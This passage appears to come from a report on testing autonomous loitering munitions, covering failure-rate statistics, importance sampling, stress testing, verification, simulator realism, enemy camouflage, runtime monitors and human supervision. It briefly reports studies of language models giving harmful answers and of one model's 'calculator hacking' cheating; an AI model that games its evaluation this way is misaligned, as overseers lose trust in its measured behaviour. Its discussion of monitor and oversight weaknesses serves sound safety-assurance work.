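Under the rule of three, officials need 2,995 flights, though its "95 per cent confidence" means something slightly different from being 95 per cent sure of the claim. If they are already 80 per cent sure before testing, they need roughly two-fifths fewer flights, and if they are 90 per cent sure, nearly three-quarters fewer. At 95 per cent, they need no flights because they were already sure enough of the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that counting prior confidence could make road testing feasible if that confidence is already fairly high.

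The starting belief also has to be about a lower failure rate than the one being claimed. If officials want to show that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and start out 80 per cent confident only of that, the least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and 20 per cent just above it. No number of flights without a failure can distinguish the two rates, so the officials' confidence stays at 80 per cent.

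The prior might come from the developer's record. If a company's last eight munitions all met the target, and assessors began with no opinion of the company, the expected chance that the ninth will meet it is 9/10. That would reduce the requirement to 830 flights. But the assessors would first have to know that the earlier eight each had a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which by the rule of three takes about 30,000 uses of each without a failure. The ninth would also have to resemble them, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

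Simulator runs and held-out pictures are a more plentiful source for the prior, but they can mislead badly. An assessor who based a prior on the familiar scenes in Shaya's radar experiment would have been confident and wrong about the new ones. Officials can at least write the prior down before the trials, give their reasons, and show how the result changes under a more sceptical one. They must also avoid using evidence twice. If the engineers became confident by watching the first 200 flights, those flights cannot also count among the 830.

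### When the flights are not a fair sample

These calculations, Bayesian or not, usually assume that each test flight is an independent sample of the missions the munition will fly in war, and that it uses the same software the munition will carry then. Range trials depart from these assumptions in several ways.

Test flights are often too alike to count as independent results. Suppose testers make ten flights at each of 30 sites, with the same vehicles in the same places, and the ten flights at a site always turn out the same way. The testers have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Real flights fall somewhere between these two cases, because wind and light vary a little.

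*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may influence one another. It finds, counterintuitively, that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a reliability claim to grow towards certainty. A plausible explanation is that a record without failures could come from either a reliable weapon or a set of near-identical tests, while a few scattered failures suggest that the tests varied.

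Testers also choose conditions on purpose. A covering array includes combinations of conditions no matter how rare they are in war, so testers can't apply the rule of three to its 180 flights to get a wartime failure rate. If the tests include more crane lorries and decoys than a real mission would, a clean record probably understates how good the munition is, whereas a clean record on an empty range overstates it. Testers also can't sample in advance the decoys an enemy will choose later.

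Software changes may be the most damaging problem for a modern programme. A developer who updates the classifier every week can fly each version about 70 times at ten flights a day. If the count of test flights restarts with each update, testers can never rule out a failure rate below about 4 per cent. There is reason to restart even after a small repair, because the repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad repair could do has no upper bound.

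*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that carry some of the evidence from one version to the next, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a corrected map conversion but harder to defend for a retrained neural network, which may recognise crane lorries better and school buses worse. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a small fleet operates first and is allowed to grow as its clean record lengthens.

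### One missing condition, repeated in every copy

Suppose farmers in the war zone carry long irrigation pipes on flatbed lorries, but the test range has no such lorries. The classifier gives these lorries a score of 0.97 because the pipes look like launch tubes. On one real mission in 50, the munition encounters such a lorry, and it always attacks.

After 300 clean flights, the testers report an upper limit of 1 per cent. The true rate is at least 2 per cent, so 10,000 missions would produce about 200 wrong attacks, twice as many as the reported limit allows. More flights on the same range would increase the error. After 3,000 clean flights, the testers would report a limit of 0.1 per cent, when the true rate is at least 20 times higher.

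This failure isn't rare by the standards of the table. The testers missed it because their sample contained no pipe lorries. If they had drawn their flights at random from real missions, 149 flights would have given them a 95 per cent chance of encountering at least one.

A more realistic limit allows for conditions missing from the trials. If a share q of real missions involves such a condition, and the munition might fail every time it meets one, the overall limit after n clean flights is about q + (1 − q) × 3/n. With q at 2 per cent and 300 clean flights, that comes to 3 per cent. Adding more flights can never bring it below 2 per cent. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, the testers would have to show that untested conditions turn up in fewer than one mission in 1,000, which they cannot do with trials on the range.

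The discussion so far assumes that wrong attacks are scattered across the war. They may instead come in clusters, because every copy of the munition runs the same software. Suppose the army launches 50 munitions a day over one district. Each munition might have a separate 1 in 50 chance of meeting a pipe lorry. Alternatively, the farmers might all move their pipes on the same day, about one day in 50, and every munition launched that day would meet a lorry.

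| | Separate failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no wrong attack | 36% | 98% |
| Days with five or more | 0.3% | 2% |
| Wrong attacks on the worst 2% of days | about 4 | 50 |

The average is the same, but with separate failures the first wrong attack would probably come within a day or two, and somebody could investigate it. With a shared failure, there would most likely be no wrong attacks for weeks and then 50 at once.

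A shared failure also makes a combat record look better than it is. Ten clean days would give the army 500 clean launches, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.6 per cent. But if all the munitions launched on one day succeed or fail together, the army has seen only ten trials, which leave an upper limit of 26 per cent. A munition with this fault would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten days without a wrong attack. For the same reason, testing 10,000 copies side by side saves time only if each copy meets different conditions.

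One remedy is to buy a second classifier from another company and let the munition dive only when both agree. If each classifier errs once in 1,000 cases, both will make the same mistake once in a million cases only if their errors are unrelated, as with the two locks in a fuze. If the second classifier repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, the shared error rate is one in 10,000.

Experiments with ordinary software suggest that such repetition is common. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A lorry loaded with pipes may well be one of them, since it would look like a launcher to any network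 trained on pictures of launchers. A second classifier would probably still prevent many wrong attacks. To find out how many, testers would have to try the pair together. They would again need about three million clean trials to show that both are wrong about fewer than one vehicle in a million.

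## Finding rare failures by simulation, targeted search and proof

Nobody can fly three million clean trials, but testers can look for rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. They can make a simulator show dangerous scenes far more often than they occur in reality, or have a program search for scenes in which the weapon fails. They can also estimate the chance of a failure from how close the weapon comes to failing, or try to prove that the failure is impossible. These methods need far fewer trials, but they require other knowledge, such as how often each scene will occur in a war.

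### Importance sampling

Suppose the munition's weakness is a crane lorry with its boom folded, seen in low sun. One real mission in 1,000 includes such a lorry, and the munition attacks it on a fifth of those missions. The true rate of wrong attacks is then 1 in 5,000 missions. A simulator that copied real missions would produce about two wrong attacks in 10,000 runs, too few to measure the rate well.

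In importance sampling, testers put the lorry in half of the runs and correct for this afterwards. They give each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of scene x in real life and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. Here the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 include the lorry and about 100 end in a wrong attack. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

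100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

Testers would need about 555,000 ordinary runs to measure the rate as precisely.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, applied importance sampling to a self-driving car in simulated motorway traffic. The surrounding cars mostly drove as recorded human drivers do, but at certain moments a trained program made one of them do something dangerous. The self-driving car crashed in about 3 in 1,000 of these tests, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two kinds of test gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within about 30 per cent took 190 million ordinary tests, but only about 91,000 with importance sampling.

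The saving depends on oversampling the scenes in which the weapon fails. Suppose the munition also makes one wrong attack in the 500 runs without a crane lorry. Such scenes make up 99.9 per cent of real missions but only half of the simulated ones, so this failure has a weight of about 2, as much as 999 attacks on crane lorries. The estimate jumps from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 455, and the next batch of 1,000 runs might bring it back down. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that in complex traffic such variation can make importance sampling severely inefficient. Weighting also cannot correct for scenes the simulator never shows, such as the lorries carrying irrigation pipes.

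Subset simulation is another way to deal with the shortage of failures. It splits a rare event into more common steps, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. For example, one civilian vehicle in ten might score above 0.5. Among scenes like those, one in ten might score above 0.8, and among those, one in ten above 0.95. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 1,000, and testers can measure each step with a few hundred runs.

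Both methods need p(x), the real probability of each scene. Feng and colleagues could take it from recordings of ordinary driving, because next year's motorway traffic will be much like last year's, but nobody has recordings of a future war. The table uses the same 1,000 simulated runs and 100 wrong attacks throughout, and changes only the assumption about how often real missions include the lorry.

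| Real missions with a crane lorry in low sun | Weight of each failure | Estimated rate of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 50 |

An enemy who discovers the weakness can park a crane lorry beside every road, and the failure rate then approaches one in five. That figure depends on the simulator but not on p(x), so it may be more useful than the overall rate to a commander who knows whether there are cranes in the area.

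### Searching for failures with an optimiser

Testers can also have a program steer the simulation towards failure. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls things the weapon does not control, such as the wind, the sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. It receives a reward when the system fails and a penalty when it doesn't, which is larger the further the system was from failing. Each unlikely event it uses adds another penalty. Over thousands of attempts, it learns to cause failures by fairly plausible means. For the munition, it might move the sun, the smoke and a crane lorry until the lorry's score stayed above 0.95 for three seconds.

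Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used targeted search to look for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran 100 searches with two aircraft and 100 with three, each from a different starting position. The program found a near-collision in 18 of the two-aircraft searches and 25 of the three-aircraft ones. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system gave all three pilots the same climb rate, so they flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

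The 18 per cent measures how often a program that was trying to cause a near-collision succeeded, so it is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters that were not steered towards a near-collision, a later prototype had a near-collision risk of about 1.7 in 10,000. An unsuccessful search does not prove that a near-collision was impossible. In the other 82 searches, as Lee and colleagues point out, either none was possible from that starting position or the program failed to find one.

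Guided search also works on much better driving software than most academic studies have used. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry as another vehicle cut in front of the lorry. They added errors to the lorry's estimate of the other vehicle's position.

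| Method | Simulated runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Diffusion sampling trains a program to generate patterns of error, keeps the most dangerous 30 per cent, retrains the program on those and repeats. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and resulted from more likely errors. Adaptive stress testing tends to find one way of causing a crash and repeat it, which engineers call mode collapse. A long list of failures can therefore come from very few faults. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* discusses a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The rest differed from those four only in objects that had no effect on how the car drove.

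Not every failure in such a list is the software's fault. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from diffusion sampling as unavoidable, because the lorry's brakes could not have stopped it in time, and the other five as failures of the planner.

They assumed sensor errors as large as the lorry's safety specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor's errors, reasoning that any sensor meeting the specification should do at least as well. This is a sensible way to manage without p(x) when the danger comes from the weapon's own parts, but not when it comes from an enemy's decoys, which don't have to meet a specification.

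A search can also start from earlier failures. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2021), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of different grip. Random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find each failure. A search guided by the car's crashes during training took 24, and a second version took six. In seven of ten random searches, testers who stopped after 15,000 runs, the number used to train the car, would have found no failure and might have called it safe. Because these searches concentrate on situations where the system has failed before, they are presumably worse at finding new kinds of fault.

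Adversarial testing of a classifier similarly uses an optimiser to change a picture, or the paint on a simulated vehicle, until the score crosses the threshold. Researchers at Anthropic describe two weaknesses of such searches in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The optimiser may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or it may miss common ones because it varied the wrong things. The rarity of a failure is less reassuring for a weapon than for a chatbot. A paint pattern that makes the classifier mistake a school bus for a launcher would almost never occur by accident, but an enemy with a captured munition could run the same search and paint the bus. Testers therefore need one search that penalises unlikely events, to find accidents, and another limited only by what an enemy could build.

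### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict language model failures that had not yet appeared in testing. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. The researchers therefore measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, not just whether one occurred, and looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added questions.

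Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1.7 per cent chance of a harmful answer. If p is the worst question's chance of a harmful answer, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

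The researchers tried this forecasting method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 questions from a test of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts of the worst question were too low about a third of the time. They forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, because checking larger forecasts would have been too expensive.

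The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that nobody adapts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) drew test and later prompts from different families, and the forecast error for the original model rose in nine of ten repetitions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare behaviour in 12 models, but again only for a fixed, stated mix of prompts.

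Measuring tiny probabilities by asking a language model the same question thousands of times is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sped this up with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered version and weighted each one to correct for the change. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could calculate the weights exactly because they had both versions of the model, and a language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give. Testers of the munition can't calculate exact weights this way because they don't know the probabilities of the scenes in a war.

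Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For one model, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase with the same meaning. A forecast therefore needs a wide sample of questions, because a low estimate for one wording is little evidence that the chance is low for another.

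The munition's classifier always gives the same picture the same score, so testers would learn nothing by repeating a picture. If none of 10,000 civilian vehicles scored above the threshold of 0.95, they could fit a curve to the ten highest scores and estimate how many in a million would. They would learn more this way than from a count of zero failures, and they could also spot a classifier that scored many civilian vehicles just below the threshold. But the curve describes only the kinds of vehicle in the sample. A lorry loaded with irrigation pipes might score 0.97 even if every vehicle in the sample scored below 0.5.

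### What engineers can prove about a neural network

Formal verification aims to prove a claim mathematically for every case in a stated range. Engineers write a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second. For the munition, they might take one picture of a crane lorry and ask whether any small change in the brightness of its pixels could push the score above 0.95. The verifier either proves that no such change exists, produces an altered picture that scores above 0.95, or runs out of time.

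Most verifiers calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce. If the highest possible score is below 0.95, the proof is complete. However, these ranges can be much too wide. Suppose part of a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. With thousands of inputs, the number of pieces can become unmanageable.

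An annual competition shows which problems researchers now attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with as few as 100 and as many as 138 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One of the smallest was a controller with 275 parameters and six inputs, and verifiers had to determine whether it kept a system stable. Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest network was an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs, and the verifiers had six hours in total for 18 questions about it.

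What a proof covers depends more on the network's number of inputs than on its number of parameters. Engineers can check a network with five inputs for every encounter in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but they usually check one with 150,000 inputs only for tiny changes to a single picture. A proof about one picture of a crane lorry doesn't cover the same lorry from another angle, because nearly every pixel would be different. For larger networks, some verifiers give a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the munition's processor rounds numbers, which can change the result when a score is very close to the threshold.

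Proof suits other parts of the munition better. Engineers could probably prove that the software never starts a dive after 40 minutes, or when the munition's estimated position is outside the search area. No number of test flights could provide these useful guarantees. But they depend on a correct clock and position, so a false navigation signal could still bring the munition down on a town without the software breaking either rule.

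Engineers cannot prove that the munition "never attacks a civilian", because they cannot write that rule as a condition on its sensor readings. Whether a person is a civilian depends on who they are and what they are doing, and the camera may record neither. Suppose an enemy crew drives a launcher along a road, and a week later a scrap dealer drives the same launcher along the same road in the same light. The two pictures could be identical, in which case the classifier must give them the same score, and no condition on the pixels can permit an attack on the crew while forbidding one on the dealer.

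To prove that a weapon "never attacks a school bus", engineers would need to define every arrangement of pixels that shows a bus. Nobody can do that, which is largely why they train classifiers. Another network can define the images instead. Ladner and colleagues include a problem in which a generator produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the vehicle's distance, and a second network classifies the images. A verifier can then examine every image the generator can make, but the proof doesn't cover a bus covered in mud if the generator never produces one.

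### How realistic the simulator is

Importance sampling, guided search and proofs about generated pictures all have the same weakness, because they describe a simulated world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can be easier than reality, which gives testers false confidence, or it can produce failures that would never really happen, which wastes engineers' time. Earlier studies had found that different simulators can give different results for the same driving software, and that failures found in simulation may only partly recur on a real vehicle.

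Testers can measure both kinds of error by staging the same scenes on a range and in the simulator. Suppose the munition makes a wrong dive in 10 of 100 real scenes. If the simulator reproduces seven of these and adds five that did not happen, it has missed three real failures and raised five false alarms. This comparison is a better check than whether the pictures look realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies, warn that making a simulation more realistic doesn't by itself show that a driving system will behave the same way in it as in reality. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of agreement with reality, such as what the sensors detect and how the vehicle responds.

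Forecasts from simulation can be far off even when most of the input is real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. A perfect copy of the live product would have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. OpenAI could discover these errors because it released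 the model and counted how often it misbehaved, and the conditions it had to simulate were far easier to copy than a battlefield.

Armed forces rely on simulators because some tests are impossible without them. The F-35 fighter has to survive among many modern air-defence systems at once, and no American range could provide enough of them. The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly the aircraft against simulated threats. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, says in its report for the 2024 fiscal year that the simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 possible by presenting dense threats that testers could not have staged in the open air. The simulator was years late, which delayed the decision on full-rate production.

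The office also requires testers to check simulations against live data. For the F-35, flights on real ranges can provide some of that data, and a pilot is still in the cockpit to notice when the world differs from the model. For the munition's simulator, testers have little live data on towns under attack or an enemy's newest decoys. In general, simulators are hardest to check in the dangerous and unusual scenes for which testers most need them.

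Simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes because testers can check them in the real world. If a search finds that a crane lorry at a certain angle scores 0.97 as a target, testers can park one on a range and check the fault in an afternoon. No similar check can confirm a result of no wrong attacks in a million simulated flights. Guided search is therefore probably the most valuable of these methods during development, although it gives no failure rate. Officials need a rate to decide whether to field the weapon, and to get one they have to trust both the simulator and a guess about the conditions the weapon will meet in war.

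Self-driving cars are the best evidence that simulation misses faults. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a telephone pole in an alley in Phoenix, although the company had simulated billions of miles of driving. The crash damaged the car but injured no one. The software had underestimated the hazard from the pole, and Waymo updated more than 600 cars. Cummings (2026), an engineering professor, argues from the record of such cars in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that only real-world testing reveals some hidden faults, and that relying on simulation alone for AI in weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. Cummings wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and agree on common test methods, but does not conclude that they should ban these weapons. More ranges would help, but they might still miss a fault like Waymo's, because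 the pole stood in an ordinary alley that nobody had thought to treat as a special case. Waymo found the fault because its cars were already driving through the city every day.

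## What happens when conditions change after fielding

After an autonomous weapon is fielded, developers update its software, commanders send it to new places, and the enemy looks for its weaknesses. These changes can make a sound test result stop applying.

### How a rare failure becomes a common one

Suppose the classifier misses 10 per cent of launchers in ordinary paint and 70 per cent of launchers with bold stripes. If one launcher in 100 has stripes, the munition misses about 11 per cent of launchers overall. If the enemy then paints stripes on 80 per cent of its launchers, the figure rises to 58 per cent, although the software has not changed.

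Russian forces have tried something like this in Ukraine. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, described Russian vehicles painted in patterns like the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, the stripes appeared on supply lorries as Ukraine stepped up medium-range drone strikes on the routes they used. Some of those strikes used the Hornet, an American loitering munition whose software can pick out possible targets.

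Striped vehicles no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on, Todd Humphreys explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from RNL, a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, but the painters can then change the pattern. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation body, says that both sides keep adapting in this way. None of these reports gives a measured drop in detections, so the paint may work less well than the Russians hope.

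Decoys exploit the opposite error. In January 2026 UNITED24 Media described Russian footage of drones striking what looked like American-made M270 rocket launchers, some of which were dummies. Navigation and radio links have changed quickly too. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) counts eight phases of drone development in four years of war, or about one every six months, so a test programme that took a year could easily finish two phases behind. When Russia improved its satellite-navigation equipment, Ukrainian crews had to rely more on subtler methods such as broadcasting false coordinates. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, appeared in 2024.

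Paint and decoys mostly make a weapon less useful rather than more dangerous to civilians. The danger may come from how people respond to them. If the munition fails to recognise most launchers, a commander will want to lower the classifier's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. A hastily retrained classifier might also associate stripes with launchers and attack a lorry with a striped tarpaulin.

Conditions can also change without enemy action. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that was designed for a minor conflict and relies on satellite navigation. Commanders might later need it in a major war where the signal is unavailable. Its earlier test results would still be correct, but only for the job it was designed to do.

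### Restricting use to tested conditions

Commanders can keep the munition out of conditions that testers have not tried. Suppose that in 1,000 missions it destroys 500 launchers and makes 20 wrong attacks, all on lorries carrying irrigation pipes. If 300 of those missions are over irrigated farmland and account for 150 of the launchers and 18 of the wrong attacks, banning farmland missions would prevent 90% of the wrong attacks but also reduce the number of launchers destroyed by 30%.

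That trade-off looks good only while the enemy hasn't noticed where the munitions are never used. If it moves half its other launchers onto the farmland, the remaining missions will destroy about 175 launchers instead of 350. The farmers will also have launchers parked beside their houses, and other weapons may attack those launchers.

Shrinking the search area reduces the number of wrong attacks per launcher destroyed only if the army has evidence that the launcher is in the smaller area. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the classifier mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher. A box of 10 by 10 kilometres contains 200 civilian vehicles, so the chance of a wrong attack is about 2 per cent. A box of 5 by 5 kilometres contains 50, so the chance is about 0.5 per cent. But if the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger box, the smaller one is only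 a quarter as likely to contain it, and the army would make as many wrong attacks as before for each launcher it destroyed. If reconnaissance shows an 80 per cent chance that the launcher is in the smaller box, the army would lose a fifth of its successes but avoid three-quarters of the wrong attacks.

A shorter time limit mainly protects against changes on the ground. If a reconnaissance drone finds no civilians in the area at noon, that is better evidence about the next 10 minutes than about the next 40. But in 10 minutes the munition can search only about a quarter of the area it could search in 40.

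Limits on target type work best for objects that are always military, such as missile launchers. Under such a limit, the army could not use the munition against supply lorries, which look much like civilian ones and are among the main targets of Ukraine's medium-range drones. A rule that no civilians may be present would prevent the most harm, but a commander can apply it only with recent reconnaissance, and few places worth defending against air attack have no civilians nearby.

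These restrictions limit where and when the munition flies, but they cannot stop the enemy from using new paint, decoys or false navigation signals in an area where testers found no problems.

### Runtime monitors and the problem of a safe action

A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks the complex software during use and can override it. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning the same readings always produce the same response.

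The munition's classifier and decision rule might propose a command, such as "continue the dive", ten times a second. The monitor reads the time, height and position, preferably from its own sensors, and calculates where the munition would be a moment later if it carried out the command. If the munition could still abort safely from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it hands control to a simple backup program, which aborts the attack and flies the munition to its self-destruct point.

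The monitor has to look ahead because the munition is too low to abort in the last two seconds of a dive. If detecting a problem and switching programs takes half a second, the monitor must begin that process at least two and a half seconds before impact. If a car pulls up beside the launcher after that, the monitor cannot abort the strike.

This design is very practical because engineers can test a small monitor thoroughly, and perhaps prove that it works, then leave it unchanged while developers change the classifier every week. With a correct clock and position, the monitor would reliably prevent dives after the time limit or outside the search area. This barely reduces the weapon's usefulness, because commanders did not want those attacks anyway.

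The Department of Defense says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. As with proofs, engineers cannot write "never attack a civilian" as a limit on sensor readings. One substitute is to abort the attack if the object looks unlike anything in the training set, but the software that checks for this is usually learned too, and is harder to verify.

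Suppose this check stops 90 per cent of attacks on pipe lorries and, by mistake, 5 per cent of attacks on launchers. Over the same 1,000 missions, wrong attacks fall from 20 to two, and the munition destroys 475 launchers instead of 500. Then the enemy paints stripes on its launchers. If the check treats 90 per cent of them as unfamiliar, the munition destroys at most 50. The check is still doing what its designers intended, but the enemy has used it to block most attacks on launchers.

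A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. On a test range there usually is one, such as flying home or handing control to a safety pilot. In war, holding fire carries its own risk, because a launcher left intact may later shoot down an aircraft. But the commander can often send another munition, so aborting is a reasonable default.

A ship's defensive gun may have no safe default. Suppose its radar detects a fast object that the software cannot identify. If the object is a missile, holding fire will lead to six deaths on average. If it is a friendly jet, firing will kill the two people aboard. To minimise expected deaths, the gun should fire when the chance of a missile is above 25 per cent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the gun should fire only when that chance is above 96 per cent. The right default therefore depends on what else may be in the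 sky, which designers cannot know in advance. The calculation also counts sailors' and passengers' lives equally, which some lawyers and naval officers might not accept.

### A person who can stop the attack

Engineers could add a video link to the munition so that an operator sees each object before impact. The operator might have 13 seconds to decide, counting the three seconds during which the score must stay high and the first ten seconds of a 12-second dive.

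The value of having an operator who can stop an attack depends on what the munition does when the link to the operator fails. Suppose the link works on 70 per cent of missions, and that the operator recognises 80 per cent of pipe lorries and never stops an attack on a real launcher.

| Over 1,000 missions | Launchers destroyed | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 500 | 20 |
| Operator can stop an attack | 500 | about 9 |
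| Operator must approve each attack | 350 | about 3 |

When the operator must approve each attack, every mission without a link is aborted, and 150 fewer launchers are hit. When the operator can only stop attacks, the munition attacks unsupervised if the link fails, and six of the nine wrong attacks happen on those missions. Euromaidan Press reports that a Brave1 spokesperson told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a human always authorises Ukrainian drone strikes, which is closer to the last row.

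Links often fail where the fighting is heaviest. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, relays a Bloomberg report citing unnamed sources who said Russian jamming repeatedly cut the connection between operators and the HX-2, a German strike drone. *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, by Chomsky, reports that the drone's maker, Helsing, disputes Bloomberg's account. Kostiuk and colleagues find that armed forces in Ukraine use onboard image recognition especially where jamming disrupts communications. Human supervision is therefore least available where autonomy is most useful. A fibre-optic cable keeps the link open, but it would probably snag behind a munition that circles for 40 minutes.

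Operators are also targets. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) describe how Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Moving the operators further back protects them but lengthens their link to the drones.

Even with a perfect link, one person can check only so many attacks. The Hornet's design allows one operator to supervise several drones. Suppose an operator watches ten munitions, each of which sends six alerts an hour at random times, and needs ten seconds to examine each picture. The operator is busy for 600 seconds of every hour, so one alert in six arrives while the operator is still examining an earlier one. With 20 munitions, it is one in three. More alerts will overlap if the munitions share a failure. If all the farmers move their pipes on the same morning, the alerts will come together, when the operator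 has the most mistakes to catch.

People also tend to stop checking software carefully when it is nearly always right. Richard and colleagues add that operators lose track of how a system behaves as it changes, so weekly updates may leave them relying on experience with an older version. They conclude that "human oversight cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". Testers would need to measure how many wrong attacks tired operators stop, in tests with as many munitions and as unreliable a link as in war.

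### Retesting and reports from the field

After each update, testers have to find out which old results still apply. They can store every past test scene and run the new version through all of them overnight. Suppose the old version makes 40 errors on 10,000 stored scenes and the new one makes 25. The total is lower, but ten of those 25 errors may be on scenes that the old version got right. Testers need to look at these ten individually, because they might all involve the same kind of object, such as school buses.

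Flights take much longer. The 299 clean flights that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 take 30 days. If developers need two weeks to photograph the enemy's new paint and retrain the classifier, the tested version arrives after six weeks. An enemy that repaints every month will already have repainted by then. The army could settle for 50 clean flights, which take five days but rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. It could also keep using the old version, even though it misses most of the painted launchers.

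The Department of Defense accepts that testing has to continue after fielding. Its guidebook recommends recording how weapons perform in service, collecting reports from users, and having red teams attack the fielded version. This work takes people and equipment away from operations.

Near misses can give much earlier warning than wrong attacks. Suppose that in every 1,000 missions the munition makes one wrong attack, and in another 20 a civilian vehicle scores above 0.95 for a second or two. At 50 launches a day, the first near miss would come after about one day on average, and the first wrong attack after about 20. The incident repository that senators have proposed would collect both.

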